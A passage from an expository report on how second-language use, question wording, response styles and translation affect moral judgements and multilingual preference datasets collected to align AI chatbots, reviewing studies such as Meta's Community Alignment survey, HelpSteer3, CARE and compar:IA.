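Dias Costa accepts that people choose differently in a foreign language but denies that they reason better. Working in a second language takes effort, and people have fewer words in it for moral ideas. Saying that five deaths are worse than one needs little more than arithmetic, but explaining why it can be worse to kill someone than to let someone die takes a richer vocabulary. People therefore fall back on counting outcomes. Dias Costa calls this a loss of "justificatory texture", meaning the richness of the reasons behind a choice.

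Experiments that measure people's concern for outcomes and for rules separately provide the main evidence. Researchers add dilemmas in which the harm would be wrong by either standard, such as killing one person to spare five others minor injuries. They then compare how often people refuse:

U = P(refuse | harm not worth it) − P(refuse | harm worth it)

D = P(refuse | harm worth it) ÷ (1 − U)

Harm is "worth it" here if it would produce the better outcome. U measures concern for outcomes and D measures concern for moral rules. Suppose that people using their native language refuse 90% of the time when the harm isn't worth it and 60% when it is. U is 0.30 and D is about 0.86. If they refuse 80% and 55% of the time in a foreign language, U falls to 0.25 and D to about 0.73. They accept harm that is worth it 45% of the time instead of 40%, so the usual dilemmas alone would make them look more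 utilitarian, even though they care less about both outcomes and rules.

Białek and colleagues cite several studies in which a foreign language weakened both concern for rules and concern for outcomes. They use invented numbers to show how this could explain why a foreign language changes choices in the footbridge dilemma but not in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, concern for rules might start at 10 and concern for outcomes at 8. If a foreign language weakens both by a quarter, they fall to 7.5 and 6. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.5, so more people choose to push the man. If both concerns start at 8 in the switch dilemma, they both fall to 6 and choices stay the same.

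This undermines the idea that a foreign language makes people better utilitarians, but it doesn't show that limited expression is the cause, because duller emotions could also weaken both concerns. Hu and colleagues used the same method in their second study and found no effect of language on either measure, although people with weaker Spanish showed less concern for rules.

The reasons people give for their choices provide more specific support. Kyriakou and Mavrou describe an earlier study in which Spanish speakers explained their answers to the footbridge dilemma. In Spanish, many said they had no right to decide who lives and dies. In English, the most common argument was that one death is better than five. But people who decide to push will give reasons for pushing in either language. Testing Dias Costa's prediction would be more informative because it compares the reasons of people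 who made the same choice, but the article is theoretical and reports no new data.

The argument also has a gap, because most of these experiments ask only for a yes or a no, so participants don't have to explain themselves. Dias Costa suggests that reasons that are hard to say are also hard to notice, which is possible but needs testing. And some rule-based reasons, such as "killing is wrong", are very easy to say, even for someone a few weeks into an English course.

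Dias Costa also cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which mental load, time pressure and similar burdens had no clear overall effect on choices in sacrificial dilemmas. Dias Costa replies that effort limits the reasons people can express but need not make them more utilitarian. This makes the claim easier to defend, but it also makes it harder to explain why people's choices change in a second language.

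These findings give a developer little reason to treat second-language answers as wiser. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), an overview chapter, concludes that using a foreign language improves outcomes when emotion would bias a decision and worsens them when people need to be sensitive to social norms. Many questions about how a chatbot should behave are about social norms.

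### From the footbridge to a chatbot

The effect could be smaller when people rank chatbot replies than when they consider the footbridge dilemma. Nobody dies in the ranking task, and participants judge advice instead of imagining an act of violence. In the question about the young man with a sick father, all four replies might be sensible. The task is therefore closer to the everyday judgements for which Zhu and colleagues found no effect.

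Other differences could make the effect larger. Participants have to read four replies, which is more reading than one short dilemma, and judge tone as well as content. A second-language reader may miss that a reply is tactful or slightly cold. The answer format could matter too. Zhu and colleagues found an effect of 0.27 when people rated impersonal dilemmas on a scale with several points, compared with 0.05 for two-option answers. CoVal's ratings of criteria might therefore show shifts that a simple vote would not.

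It's also unclear which reply would rank higher in a second language. If a second language makes norms less accessible, the woman in Nairobi might rank the reply about duty to his father lower in English. If it makes her deliberate more, she might prefer either reply, because taking the job abroad is not obviously better for everyone. A developer therefore can't use the footbridge result to correct English answers for a fixed utilitarian bias.

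In both of Muda and colleagues' experiments, people found false headlines more believable in a foreign language, so second-language participants might also give too much credit to a confident but inaccurate reply. Saile and Hüttl-Maack (2026) found in three experiments that chatbots felt more socially present, as if someone were really there, when people talked to them in a learned foreign language. Those experiments were about marketing, but a similar impression could make a reply seem warmer than it would in the participant's own language.

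No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to a native or second language and asked them to rank AI responses by the values they express. OpenAI's survey can't show whether language affects these rankings, because everyone read the responses in English and there are no native-language rankings from comparable people.

A fair test could borrow the crossed design from Costa and colleagues. Researchers would recruit native English speakers who learned Spanish later and native Spanish speakers who learned English later, then randomly assign each person a language. Everyone should pass comprehension checks in both languages before being assigned one, so that screening doesn't remove more people from one group. Bilingual reviewers should compare the two versions of each reply for tone as well as meaning.

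Some prompts should set a rule against a good outcome, and in others both should favour the same reply. Without the second kind, researchers couldn't tell a stronger concern for outcomes from a weaker concern for both rules and outcomes. Researchers should also ask participants how confident they are in their rankings, and include a few replies with factual mistakes to see who notices.

By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting an effect of 0.32 would take about 160 people answering in their native language and 160 in their second. Detecting an effect of 0.12 would take about 1,100 in each group. The researchers could also let a random half of the second-language group explain their rankings in their native language, as OpenAI's participants could. If that half said more about duties and promises than the other half, even among people who chose the same reply, that would be good evidence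 for Dias Costa's claim about expression.

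## How wording and answer options change answers within one language

Rewording a question in English can change the answers substantially, by more than 20 points in some well-known experiments. It is therefore useful to compare a gap between English and Swahili answers with the gap that rewording produces within English.

### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941, Donald Rugg published an experiment on Americans' views about free speech. A random half of the sample heard the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". According to Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?*, 75% would not allow such speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Not allowing a speech means forbidding it, so the two figures should have matched.

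Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran three similar experiments in the mid-1970s about a speech by a communist. Between 44% and 48% of Americans would not allow the speech, but only about half as many would forbid it, according to Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?*. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them.

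The size of the gap between answers to differently worded questions is hard to predict. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running US study, 34% said they would forbid a speech by an "admitted communist" and 35% said they would not allow one. Frankovic, who ran surveys for CBS News, calls double-digit gaps the exception.

The difference in Rugg's results may come from people who would say no to both questions. He found that 75% would not allow the speeches and 46% would not forbid them, so at least 21% must have been willing to do so. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults, reported in *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, support the idea that these are mostly people who don't care much about the issue and don't want to endorse either a ban or the activity.

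"Forbid" also sounds harsh, so people may want stronger reasons before they agree to it. But *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) reports ten experiments in which harshness explained only part of the gap. People with similar attitudes expressed them differently depending on the verb, and answers to "allow" questions had less definite meanings. If so, neither question is simply the biased one. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly see framing effects in general as sensible responses to messages that convey different information.

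None of these experiments compared "the AI should not give medical advice" with "the AI should avoid giving medical advice", but the two would probably get different votes. "Should not", read strictly, rules out the behaviour, while "should avoid" leaves room for exceptions. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to cool a burn before the ambulance comes could vote for "avoid" and against "should not". People without strong views may also find the milder version easier to accept.

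A difference of a few percentage points in agreement would be enough to change the result. In the American vote on a constitution, a statement needed a group-aware consensus score of about 0.723 to pass. The strict version would score 0.69 and fail if 83% of each group agreed with it, while the milder one would score 0.77 and pass with 88% agreement in each group.

The choice between "forbid" and "allow" may also affect how people respond to arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in Polish, with 655 participants, on genetically modified organisms, euthanasia and barbecues in public places. People who considered whether to forbid something changed their minds more after reading arguments than people who considered whether to allow it. In a project where participants discuss proposals before voting, the choice of verb could therefore influence the discussion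 as well as the vote.

### One word in eleven countries

The forbid/allow gap seems to persist across languages. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) cites a project that found it in 36 samples from ten countries, in seven languages. The paper's own study shows that other wording effects may not persist across languages.

They repeated another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about a person who wanted to give a speech against churches and religion. Some people were asked whether to allow this person "to speak", and others whether to allow "the freedom to speak". In the United States in 1974, adding "the freedom" raised support for the speech from 65.8% to 71.7%.

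Silber and colleagues tried both versions on 23,370 people in 11 countries. The extra words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. The researchers argue that the effect depends on how prominent freedom is in a country's culture, which they judged from values surveys and national anthem lyrics. With only 11 countries, other differences between them could explain the pattern just as well.

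A translator can translate every word of a question accurately and still lose its persuasive effect. A principle about respecting "the user's freedom" might gain votes from that phrase in American English but not elsewhere.

### Agreeing out of habit

People also have habits in how they use answer options, which survey researchers call response styles. These include tendencies to agree with whatever a survey proposes (acquiescence), to choose the ends of a scale (extreme answering), and to choose the middle (midpoint answering).

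These habits vary between countries. Baumgartner and Weijters conclude from earlier research that people in individualistic countries tend to acquiesce less, and to choose the middle less and the ends more. They also describe a 2006 study by Harzing in which people who answered in English as a second language chose the middle more often, and the ends less often, than people who answered in their native language. Ratings of emotion can go the other way, because emotional labels feel weaker in a second language and people pick more extreme ones to express the same feeling.

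Translated labels can also change which answers people choose. "Strongly agree" could become *fortement d'accord* in French, which is literal but sounds odd, or *tout à fait d'accord*, which sounds natural but is closer to "completely agree". Baumgartner and Weijters recommend the natural phrase because people choose unfamiliar labels less often.

For an agree/disagree vote on a rule, the main worry is acquiescence. If a share *a* of voters agree with everything, and a share *s* of the others support the rule, then

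recorded support = a + (1 − a)s

If 65% of the people who consider the rule support it in each language (*s* = 65%), but 5% of English readers and 20% of Swahili readers agree out of habit, the rule gets about 67% agreement in English and 72% in Swahili.

Organisers can estimate *a* by showing a random half of the voters the opposite rule. Support for the two versions should add up to 1 + *a*, so 72% for the rule and 48% for its opposite would suggest that 20% agree out of habit. But a true opposite is hard to write. In Rugg's experiment, the yes answers to the two questions add up to only 79%.

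People may also sincerely agree with two opposed statements. Baumgartner and Weijters report that East Asian participants tend to agree with both a statement and its reverse, which some researchers attribute to a greater tolerance of contradiction. In a study of more than 800 adults in the United States and four Asian countries, questions such as "How do you feel about people who own expensive homes?" caused fewer problems than agree-or-disagree statements.

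Another remedy is to offer two opposing views and ask which is closer to the participant's own. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that changing an agree/disagree item on women in politics to this form affected answers in the 1974 General Social Survey, and that the effect generally held up in 1982. In a separate experiment, offering a "don't know" option on a question about how courts treat criminals also changed the answers, so a project that lets people pass may get different results from one that makes them choose.

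Acquiescence can't affect a ranking, because a ranking has no statement to agree with. But extreme answering can affect ratings such as CoVal's, which run from −10 to 10. Suppose ten people like a criterion and rate it 8, and another ten dislike it just as much but avoid the ends of the scale and rate it −4. The average is 2, which looks like mild approval.

### Three pronouns in Swedish

In 2015, the Swedish Academy added the gender-neutral pronoun *hen* to its glossary, alongside *han* ("he") and *hon* ("she"). This let researchers change a single word while keeping the language and culture the same. In *Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality*, Tavits and Pérez (2019), who also ran the Estonian experiments, conducted three online experiments with 3,393 Swedish adults.

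In the first two experiments, 315 and 1,840 people saw a drawing of an androgynous figure walking a dog and described it in three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use *han*, *hon* or *hen*. Participants then made up a first name for someone interested in running for political office. Those who had used *hen* or *hon* were less likely to choose a man's name than those who had used *han*.

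People who didn't choose a man's name also thought of more women when asked to name politicians. They were slightly more in favour of women in political posts, and felt warmer toward gay and transgender people.

Random assignment shows that the pronoun changed the names people made up, but not that this change affected their opinions. People who readily imagine a woman as a candidate may have held more liberal views all along, and the paper's main analysis doesn't compare opinions directly between the pronoun groups. Even taken at face value, the effect on opinions is small. In the larger experiment, multiplying the two steps (pronoun to names, and names to opinions) gives about 0.07 standard deviations for attitudes toward gay and transgender people.

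*Hen* entered the glossary after a public debate about equality, so people might also have taken it as a hint about the answers the researchers wanted. But *hon*, an ordinary word, had at least as strong an effect on names. In the third experiment, 1,238 people listed the names that a pronoun brought to mind, and a 15-second time limit did not change the effect. Tavits and Pérez take this as evidence that people weren't just trying to give approved answers, although this experiment tested only names, not political opinions.

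A translator can't always preserve a pronoun's effect or avoid adding one. Swahili uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so if an English prompt says that a doctor has lost "his" temper, the Swahili version won't indicate that the doctor is a man.

### Screen layouts and preference questions

People who label text for AI training are also answering a kind of survey. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each of 917 people in the United States to one of five screen layouts and asked them to judge whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The definitions and the set of 3,000 tweets were the same for every layout.

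When both labels appeared on one screen, annotators marked hate speech in 26.8% of cases. When they checked all their tweets for hate speech before going back to look for offensive language, the figure was 33.5%. For offensive language, the figure ranged from 51.6% on the single screen to 59.0%. People who saw both labels at once may have ticked one and moved on, or they may have thought harder about the difference between the two, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

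Kern and colleagues then trained a separate model on each set of labels. The layout affected both the labels and the models' predictions, though the models were small by today's standards. No layout was clearly the best, so they recommend using several.

The order of questions can matter even more. Silber and colleagues describe a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said they would admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% did when first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. When people vote on a list of principles for an AI model, each principle could similarly affect their vote on the next, so organisers should shuffle the list.

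The instructions people receive affect the preference data they produce. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simple delivery game. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's preferences.) Participants compared two short stretches of driving. One might show more coins collected so far, while the other showed better decisions whose benefits had yet to appear.

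Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices slightly toward the higher score. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" seemed to shift them toward better driving, but the change was small and could have been chance. Each version had only nine participants, and a delivery game is very different from a chatbot. Showing people the relevant scores, or training them to apply one standard, had clearer effects.

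The researchers wanted people's choices to fit the training algorithm's assumptions. That makes sense if everyone already agrees on the goal, as in a game with fixed scoring. But in collective alignment, the organisers are trying to find out what people's goals are, so training participants to use a particular standard could determine their answers in advance.

The neutral question is also ambiguous. "Which reply do you prefer?" could mean the reply the woman in Nairobi would like to receive, or the one she thinks is best for the young man with the sick father. In Swahili, *kupendelea*, a common verb for "prefer", can also mean to show favouritism. "Which reply would help him most?" would be clearer in both languages, though it would leave out his father's interests.

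Participants may also answer differently if they know how their answers will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgements when they believed those judgements would train an AI. Every language version should therefore explain the purpose in the same way.

### Positive and negative principles

After the public votes, the developer still has to phrase the principles for a model. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 185 principles, some of them from Anthropic's constitution and the American public vote. A small language model used each principle to choose between two replies in 1,800 conversations. On average, it picked the reply that people had preferred 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

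Positive principles, which say what a reply should be like, had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than negative ones, which say what a reply should avoid. If negative principles matched 55% of the time, positive ones would match about 61% of the time. Principles about behaviour also matched slightly more often than principles about traits such as reliability.

But Kyrychenko and colleagues labelled existing principles as positive or negative instead of writing both versions of each one, so the two groups also differed in subject. A negative principle about caution with medical advice matched people's choices only 51.3% of the time, perhaps because few of the conversations were about medicine. Rewording it positively might have made no difference.

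The researchers also trained two models, one on Anthropic's 58 principles and one on 15 of them. A separate language model judged whether each trained model's replies fit a principle better than an untrained model's. In this test, some negative principles did best. Both trained models won about 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression, but only about 25% on putting humanity first.

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than broad ideals. That is plausible, but a negatively phrased principle about ethics scored lowest. How specific a principle is may matter more than whether it is phrased positively or negatively. To find out, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on matched wordings, such as "most honest" and "least dishonest".

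If the contrast holds up, the phrasing that best reflects people's preferences may differ from the one a model follows best. A developer would then have good reason to reword what the public approved, as long as participants could check the new wording.

### The spread between wordings as a yardstick

Organisers can't ask a question without choosing some wording, but they can measure how much the choice matters. They could write two or three versions of a rule in each language and have bilingual reviewers check that all are fair statements of the same idea. They would then randomly assign each voter one version. Here is an invented example:

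| Support for the rule | Strict wording | Mild wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Swahili | 64% | 70% | 67% |

The average gap between the languages is five points, but rewording the English version changes support by eight. If the developer had tested only the strict English and mild Swahili versions, support would have looked 12 points higher in Swahili. With only the mild English and strict Swahili versions, it would have looked two points lower in Swahili.

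A gap between languages can be real even if it is smaller than the spread between wordings. In the example, Swahili support is higher with both wordings, so a single unlucky phrase can't explain the gap. The developer should also measure the spread separately in each language, since a phrase like "the freedom" may sway people in one language but not in another.

Measuring the effect of wording takes many voters. With 1,000 voters per wording, the difference between two wordings is still uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

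Another option is to give the same person several wordings of a question, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Position* as a check on whether people have a stable preference. In their analysis of existing data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A multilingual project should be careful about removing people for inconsistency, because those answering in a second language may be inconsistent only because they misread a sentence.

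If a rule passes with one fair wording and fails with another, the organisers should publish both results. They could then ask participants which exceptions they had in mind and put a more precise rule to a new vote.

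## What multilingual preference datasets show

Several research teams have recorded, in more than one language, which chatbot replies people choose. These choices are much closer to the data developers train on than answers to questions about petrol taxes or runaway trains are. None of the teams set out to measure the effect of language, but the largest project had people in India answer in either Hindi or English.

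*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's survey of 15,000 people and its preference dataset, Community Alignment. The paper first appeared in 2025 and was revised in February 2026.

### The same prompts in five countries

For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel ideas or help with a wedding speech, and had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model write four replies to each. Professional translators translated the English prompts and replies into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. The team dropped a few prompts that made no sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American college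 entrance exam.

Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favourite from four replies to each. One reply was the model's default answer. The researchers chose the other three to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. For 70% of the prompts, they used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values.

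The differences between replies were often subtle. One prompt asks for a letter to a friend the user hasn't spoken to in a long time. The survival version is about holding on to relationships in an unforgiving world, the self-expression version includes a promise to share true feelings, and the balanced version mostly says "I miss you".

Zhang and colleagues scored a choice 1 if the reply was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. They averaged each person's scores on each scale, leaving out choices of the default. People's averages varied widely within every country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five, which is surprising because the two scales clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey. The researchers suspect that everyday prompts don't bring out the same differences as questions about God or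 abortion.

The countries would probably have looked less alike if Hindi or Portuguese strongly pushed people toward one kind of reply, so their similarity is some evidence against a large language effect on everyday requests. But each score rests on very few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts that used the two scales, or about seven per scale if split evenly. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, so the average American had fewer than three scored choices per scale.

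People who chose at random among the three remaining replies would average 0.5, and with three choices each, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24. Random choice would therefore produce wide variation within countries and little between them, which is what the survey found. Part of the pattern may be noise, though the participants surely weren't all choosing at random. The researchers could test this by checking whether each person's scores on half of the prompts predict their scores on the other half.

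Better evidence that people care about these values in replies comes from an earlier study on Remesh, the discussion platform that Global Dialogues also uses. About 200 people in each country wrote the replies they would have liked to see. The two scales stood out in what they wrote, so the team prioritized them in the main survey.

### Why Indians picked the default less often

The countries differed much more in how often people picked the default reply:

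| Country | Share of choices that went to the default |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

With four replies on offer, random choice would give 25%.

Translation can't easily explain the whole gap between Americans and Indians, because about half of the Indian participants read the replies in the original English. If they had picked the default as often as Americans did, the Hindi readers would have had to pick it only 9% of the time to bring the Indian average down to 35%. That is far below chance, so Indians who read English probably also picked the default less often than Americans. Translation could still explain part of the gap if it hurt the default more than the other three replies, which were also translated. For example, a breezy line that sounds natural in English can sound odd in Hindi.

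Careless answering could also lower the figure. But if attentive participants in India liked the default as much as Americans did, about 72% of the choices there would have to be random to bring it down to 35%. Some participants may have clicked through quickly, but it's hard to believe that so many did.

Americans may have chosen Llama's default replies because they liked the values expressed, which were mostly secular-rational or self-expression. The main analysis excluded default choices, which removed 61% of the American choices but only 35% of the Indian ones. If many Americans chose the default for its values, the two countries may differ more in values than that analysis suggests.

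The default was also less preachy. When asked for help with a wedding speech, it suggested gathering memories and giving the speech a beginning, middle and end, while another reply urged the user to honour "the collective spirit of the occasion". Americans may have been more used to this practical chatbot style. Zhang and colleagues report only the combined 35% for Indians who read Hindi and those who read English. Separate figures would help narrow down the explanation.

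### Choosing from replies written in English

A preference dataset can record only choices among the replies offered. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a loss and would find comfort in a reply that mentions faith. If all four replies are secular, the dataset will still record a preference for one of them.

To see how often this might happen, Zhang and colleagues gave the survey prompts to 21 models, including long outdated versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. In English, nearly all the models leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. When a model wrote four separate replies to a prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average, and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time.

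Adding more replies of the same kind would help slowly. If each reply has a chance q of being traditional, then

P(at least one traditional reply among n) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If all prompts are treated as alike, a 15% chance of at least one traditional reply in four means that q, the chance for a single reply, is about 4%. Participants would then have to read about 23 replies to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. The researchers instead had the model write all four replies at once and told it that the replies should "represent diverse values". That raised the chance of at least one traditional reply in four to 60%, and of at least one survival-oriented reply to 53%.

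The range of replies also limits what a model can learn, even from a perfectly consistent participant. In one test, researchers trained a small Llama model on the choices of an AI judge that always picked the more traditional reply. When the replies came from a single model in the usual way, the trained model was more traditional than the original in only 49% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Replies from 21 models raised this to 56%, and deliberately varied replies raised it to 81%.

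The language a model writes in can change the values it expresses. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the 21 models mostly stayed close to their English positions, but in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values. Asked in English to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model praised civic engagement and inclusivity. In Hindi, it wrote about free access, accuracy and saving time. The AI judge that scored the replies was somewhat less reliable on the traditional scale, where it matched the researchers' labels about 80% of the time in both English and Hindi. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, but errors specific to Hindi seem unlikely to explain the shift.

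Hindi readers in the survey saw translations of English replies, not replies a model had written in Hindi, so even the "traditional" option presented tradition as a model describes it in English. For the young man with a sick father, such a model might write that family comes first, while a Hindi-speaking uncle might tell him to bring the relatives together and decide who can help. If the survey leaves out that advice, Hindi and English readers will choose from the same four replies and may look more alike than they are.

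The prompts have the same limitation. In one English prompt, the user asks for a funny wedding toast for a groom they used to date. Even a flawless Hindi translation would describe an unusual situation in India, where families arrange most marriages.

### Inside the Community Alignment dataset

For the dataset, a labelling company hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. They made 233,319 comparisons in two rounds in 2025, 66% of them in languages other than English. In each conversation, an annotator picked the best of four replies, wrote a follow-up message, and chose again, for two to four turns. The first four replies were a default answer and three deliberately varied ones, and all later replies were deliberately varied.

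Annotators wrote the opening prompt for about 31% of the 90,256 conversations. The rest started with one of 1,146 prompts that a model had written in English and professionals had translated. The team told the model to avoid politics, human rights and mental health, among other subjects, so these prompts leave out many of the questions a constitution has to take a position on.

Community Alignment's language rules were almost the reverse of those in OpenAI's 2025 survey, where participants read English replies but could give their reasons in their native language. Its annotators outside the United States mostly read replies in their own language, but had to explain their choices in English so that the labelling company could check them. The instructions were also in English, and everyone needed some English to take part. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not represent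 places where people speak no English. The English requirement also made it harder to recruit people with less schooling. In India, 82% of the annotators had finished a degree or gone on to graduate study.

The explanations, which accompany 44% of the comparisons, may therefore be less complete than the choices. An annotator might choose a Hindi reply because it addresses an elder with the right degree of respect, then write only "more polite" because the rest is hard to explain in English. A developer who trained on the explanations as well as the choices would miss some of what the annotator meant.

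### Hindi and English readers in India

In India, neither the survey nor the dataset assigned people to Hindi or English at random. Survey participants read in the language they preferred, and about half chose each. For the dataset, the team assigned each annotator to the language they knew better.

Half of the survey's respondents preferred to read English, whereas only about one Indian in ten reported knowing it in the 2011 census. Although more people know English now, the sample is unlikely to match the whole population, even if it has the right mix of ages, regions and education levels.

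People who prefer English are also likely to differ from people who prefer Hindi in schooling, income and where they live. Hindi is mainly a language of northern and central India, and many southerners grow up with Tamil, Telugu or another Dravidian language. About 26% of the dataset's Indian annotators described themselves as Dravidian, and many of them probably knew English better than Hindi. If so, comparing the two languages would partly mean comparing north with south.

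An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose researchers ask which of two replies is better for the young man, and 60% of Hindi readers but only 45% of English readers choose the one about duty to his father. They then recruit Indians who read both languages well and randomly assign each person to one of them:

| Share choosing the reply about duty | Read in Hindi | Read in English | Gap |
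|---|---|---|---|
| People reading the language they prefer | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Bilingual people assigned at random | 54% | 49% | 5 points |

The experiment attributes five points to the language version, including any flaws in the translation. If language affects everyone by about the same amount, the other ten points are a selection effect:

15-point gap = 5 points from language + 10 points from who reads each language

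The experiment suggests that English readers would go from 45% to about 50% if they switched to Hindi, so language appears to explain only about five points of the gap between 45% and 60%. The other ten points reflect real differences between groups of people rather than an error, and a project that offered only English would miss many of those who prefer Hindi.

As with any study of bilinguals, the split may not hold for people who know only one of the languages.

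#### What the public data could show

The public dataset lists each annotator's country and assigned language, so anyone can compare the two Indian groups, but no one seems to have published a comparison. *MixDPO* (2026), which tests a method for training on varied preferences, uses only the English examples. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studies whether people prefer replies that agree with them. It repeats part of the analysis for annotators assigned to English, a group that includes both Americans and Indians.

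A comparison would be worth doing, but it couldn't settle the question. Researchers could start with the ready-made prompts, which differ only in translation, and adjust for age, gender, education, ethnicity and politics. But according to notes in the dataset's codebook, the model appears to have written replies in the language of the prompt, so Hindi and English readers saw different replies to the same question. The survey didn't have this problem. If Llama offered more traditional replies in Hindi, Hindi readers would choose more of them even if their preferences were the same as English readers'.

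Researchers could reduce this problem by labelling the values in each reply and looking only at prompts where both groups had a similar range of values to choose from. They still couldn't adjust for everything that makes someone better at English than at Hindi, such as the school they went to or the language they use at work.

### Earlier datasets and their languages

Until recently, developers who wanted preferences from around the world had to rely mainly on English data. PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, broadened the range of nationalities much more than the range of languages. Its roughly 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to 21 models, often about their values or controversial subjects, but only about 1% of its 27,172 comparisons are not in English. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of the participants came from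 the United States or Britain.

The Multilingual Alignment Prism, an unrelated safety project from the same year, collected prompts in eight languages and separated those that would be harmful anywhere from those that are harmful in a particular culture. A request for bomb-making instructions would belong in the first group, and an insult that only people in one country understand in the second. A team that wrote its prompts in English and translated them would probably miss most of the second group. But the project was designed to find harmful requests, so it can't show whether people prefer different values in different languages.

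### Prompts from native speakers

Translated prompts let researchers ask everyone the same questions, but those questions may suit one country better than another. Prompts written by native speakers are more likely to reflect what people actually ask, but each language group answers different questions. Most newer datasets use native speakers' prompts, which makes them better for training a model in a particular language but worse for comparing languages.

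NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* includes 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages other than English, including Chinese, Korean and Indonesian but not Hindi or Swahili. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and had three to five fluent speakers judge each pair of replies. They kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those differed too much. If three people found a reply about family duty slightly better than the other and two found it much worse, the dataset would keep only the three favourable judgements. This filtering makes sense for checking whether a summary is accurate, but for questions about values, it removes the disagreement that a developer needs to know about.

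Differences in the dataset that look like language-specific response styles may also have other causes. Annotators working in languages other than English gave more hedged judgements, often calling one reply only slightly better, while those who judged English and computer code were more decisive. One company managed the annotators for the other languages and another managed the rest, and Wang and colleagues think the companies may have trained people differently. The prompts in other languages may also have been easier.

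*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) covers Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with 3,490 questions about food, manners, proverbs and other cultural subjects. Native speakers wrote most of the questions, and the team translated a few from English sources. To find customs that locals take for granted, international students looked for posts about culture shock and turned them into questions. Native speakers then rated how culturally appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 10.

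Training on CARE's ratings usually improved models' answers about the three cultures, and by more than training on larger general-purpose datasets did. That supports asking native speakers, but it doesn't show how much using their language helped, because CARE is also about culture and the other datasets mostly aren't. Additional annotators mostly agreed with the nine main ones (two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers), which suggests that the ratings capture common knowledge about manners, but nine people can't represent what hundreds of millions want from a chatbot.

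*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 522 Indonesian prompts prepared by native speakers, who adapted some of them from educational materials. Two groups of annotators rated five replies to each prompt for relevance and fluency and chose a favourite. Many of the prompts are about subjects such as mathematics, coding and translation, so the choices reflect how well the replies are written more than they reflect values.

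Visitors to the French government's compar:IA site write their own prompts on any topic, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that visitors had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and that about 89% of the data was in French. The site is easy to use because it requires no account, but this means researchers don't know visitors' age, education or native language. About 9% of the prompts are in English, but their writers may be tourists, students practising their English or programmers pasting in error messages, so comparing their votes with the French ones would reveal little about the effect of language.

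PLURAL derives preferences from survey answers instead of asking people to compare replies. Agarwal and colleagues took answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries to a large international values survey and used AI models to turn them into about 500,000 English examples, each with a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. They used only English so that differences in language wouldn't obscure differences in values. But people had already answered the survey in many languages, and it draws partly on the World Values Survey, whose Mandarin version left "long-term care" out of a question about parents. An English example built from a faulty question would reproduce the error, and a developer who saw only the English couldn't detect it.

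### A dataset that could isolate language

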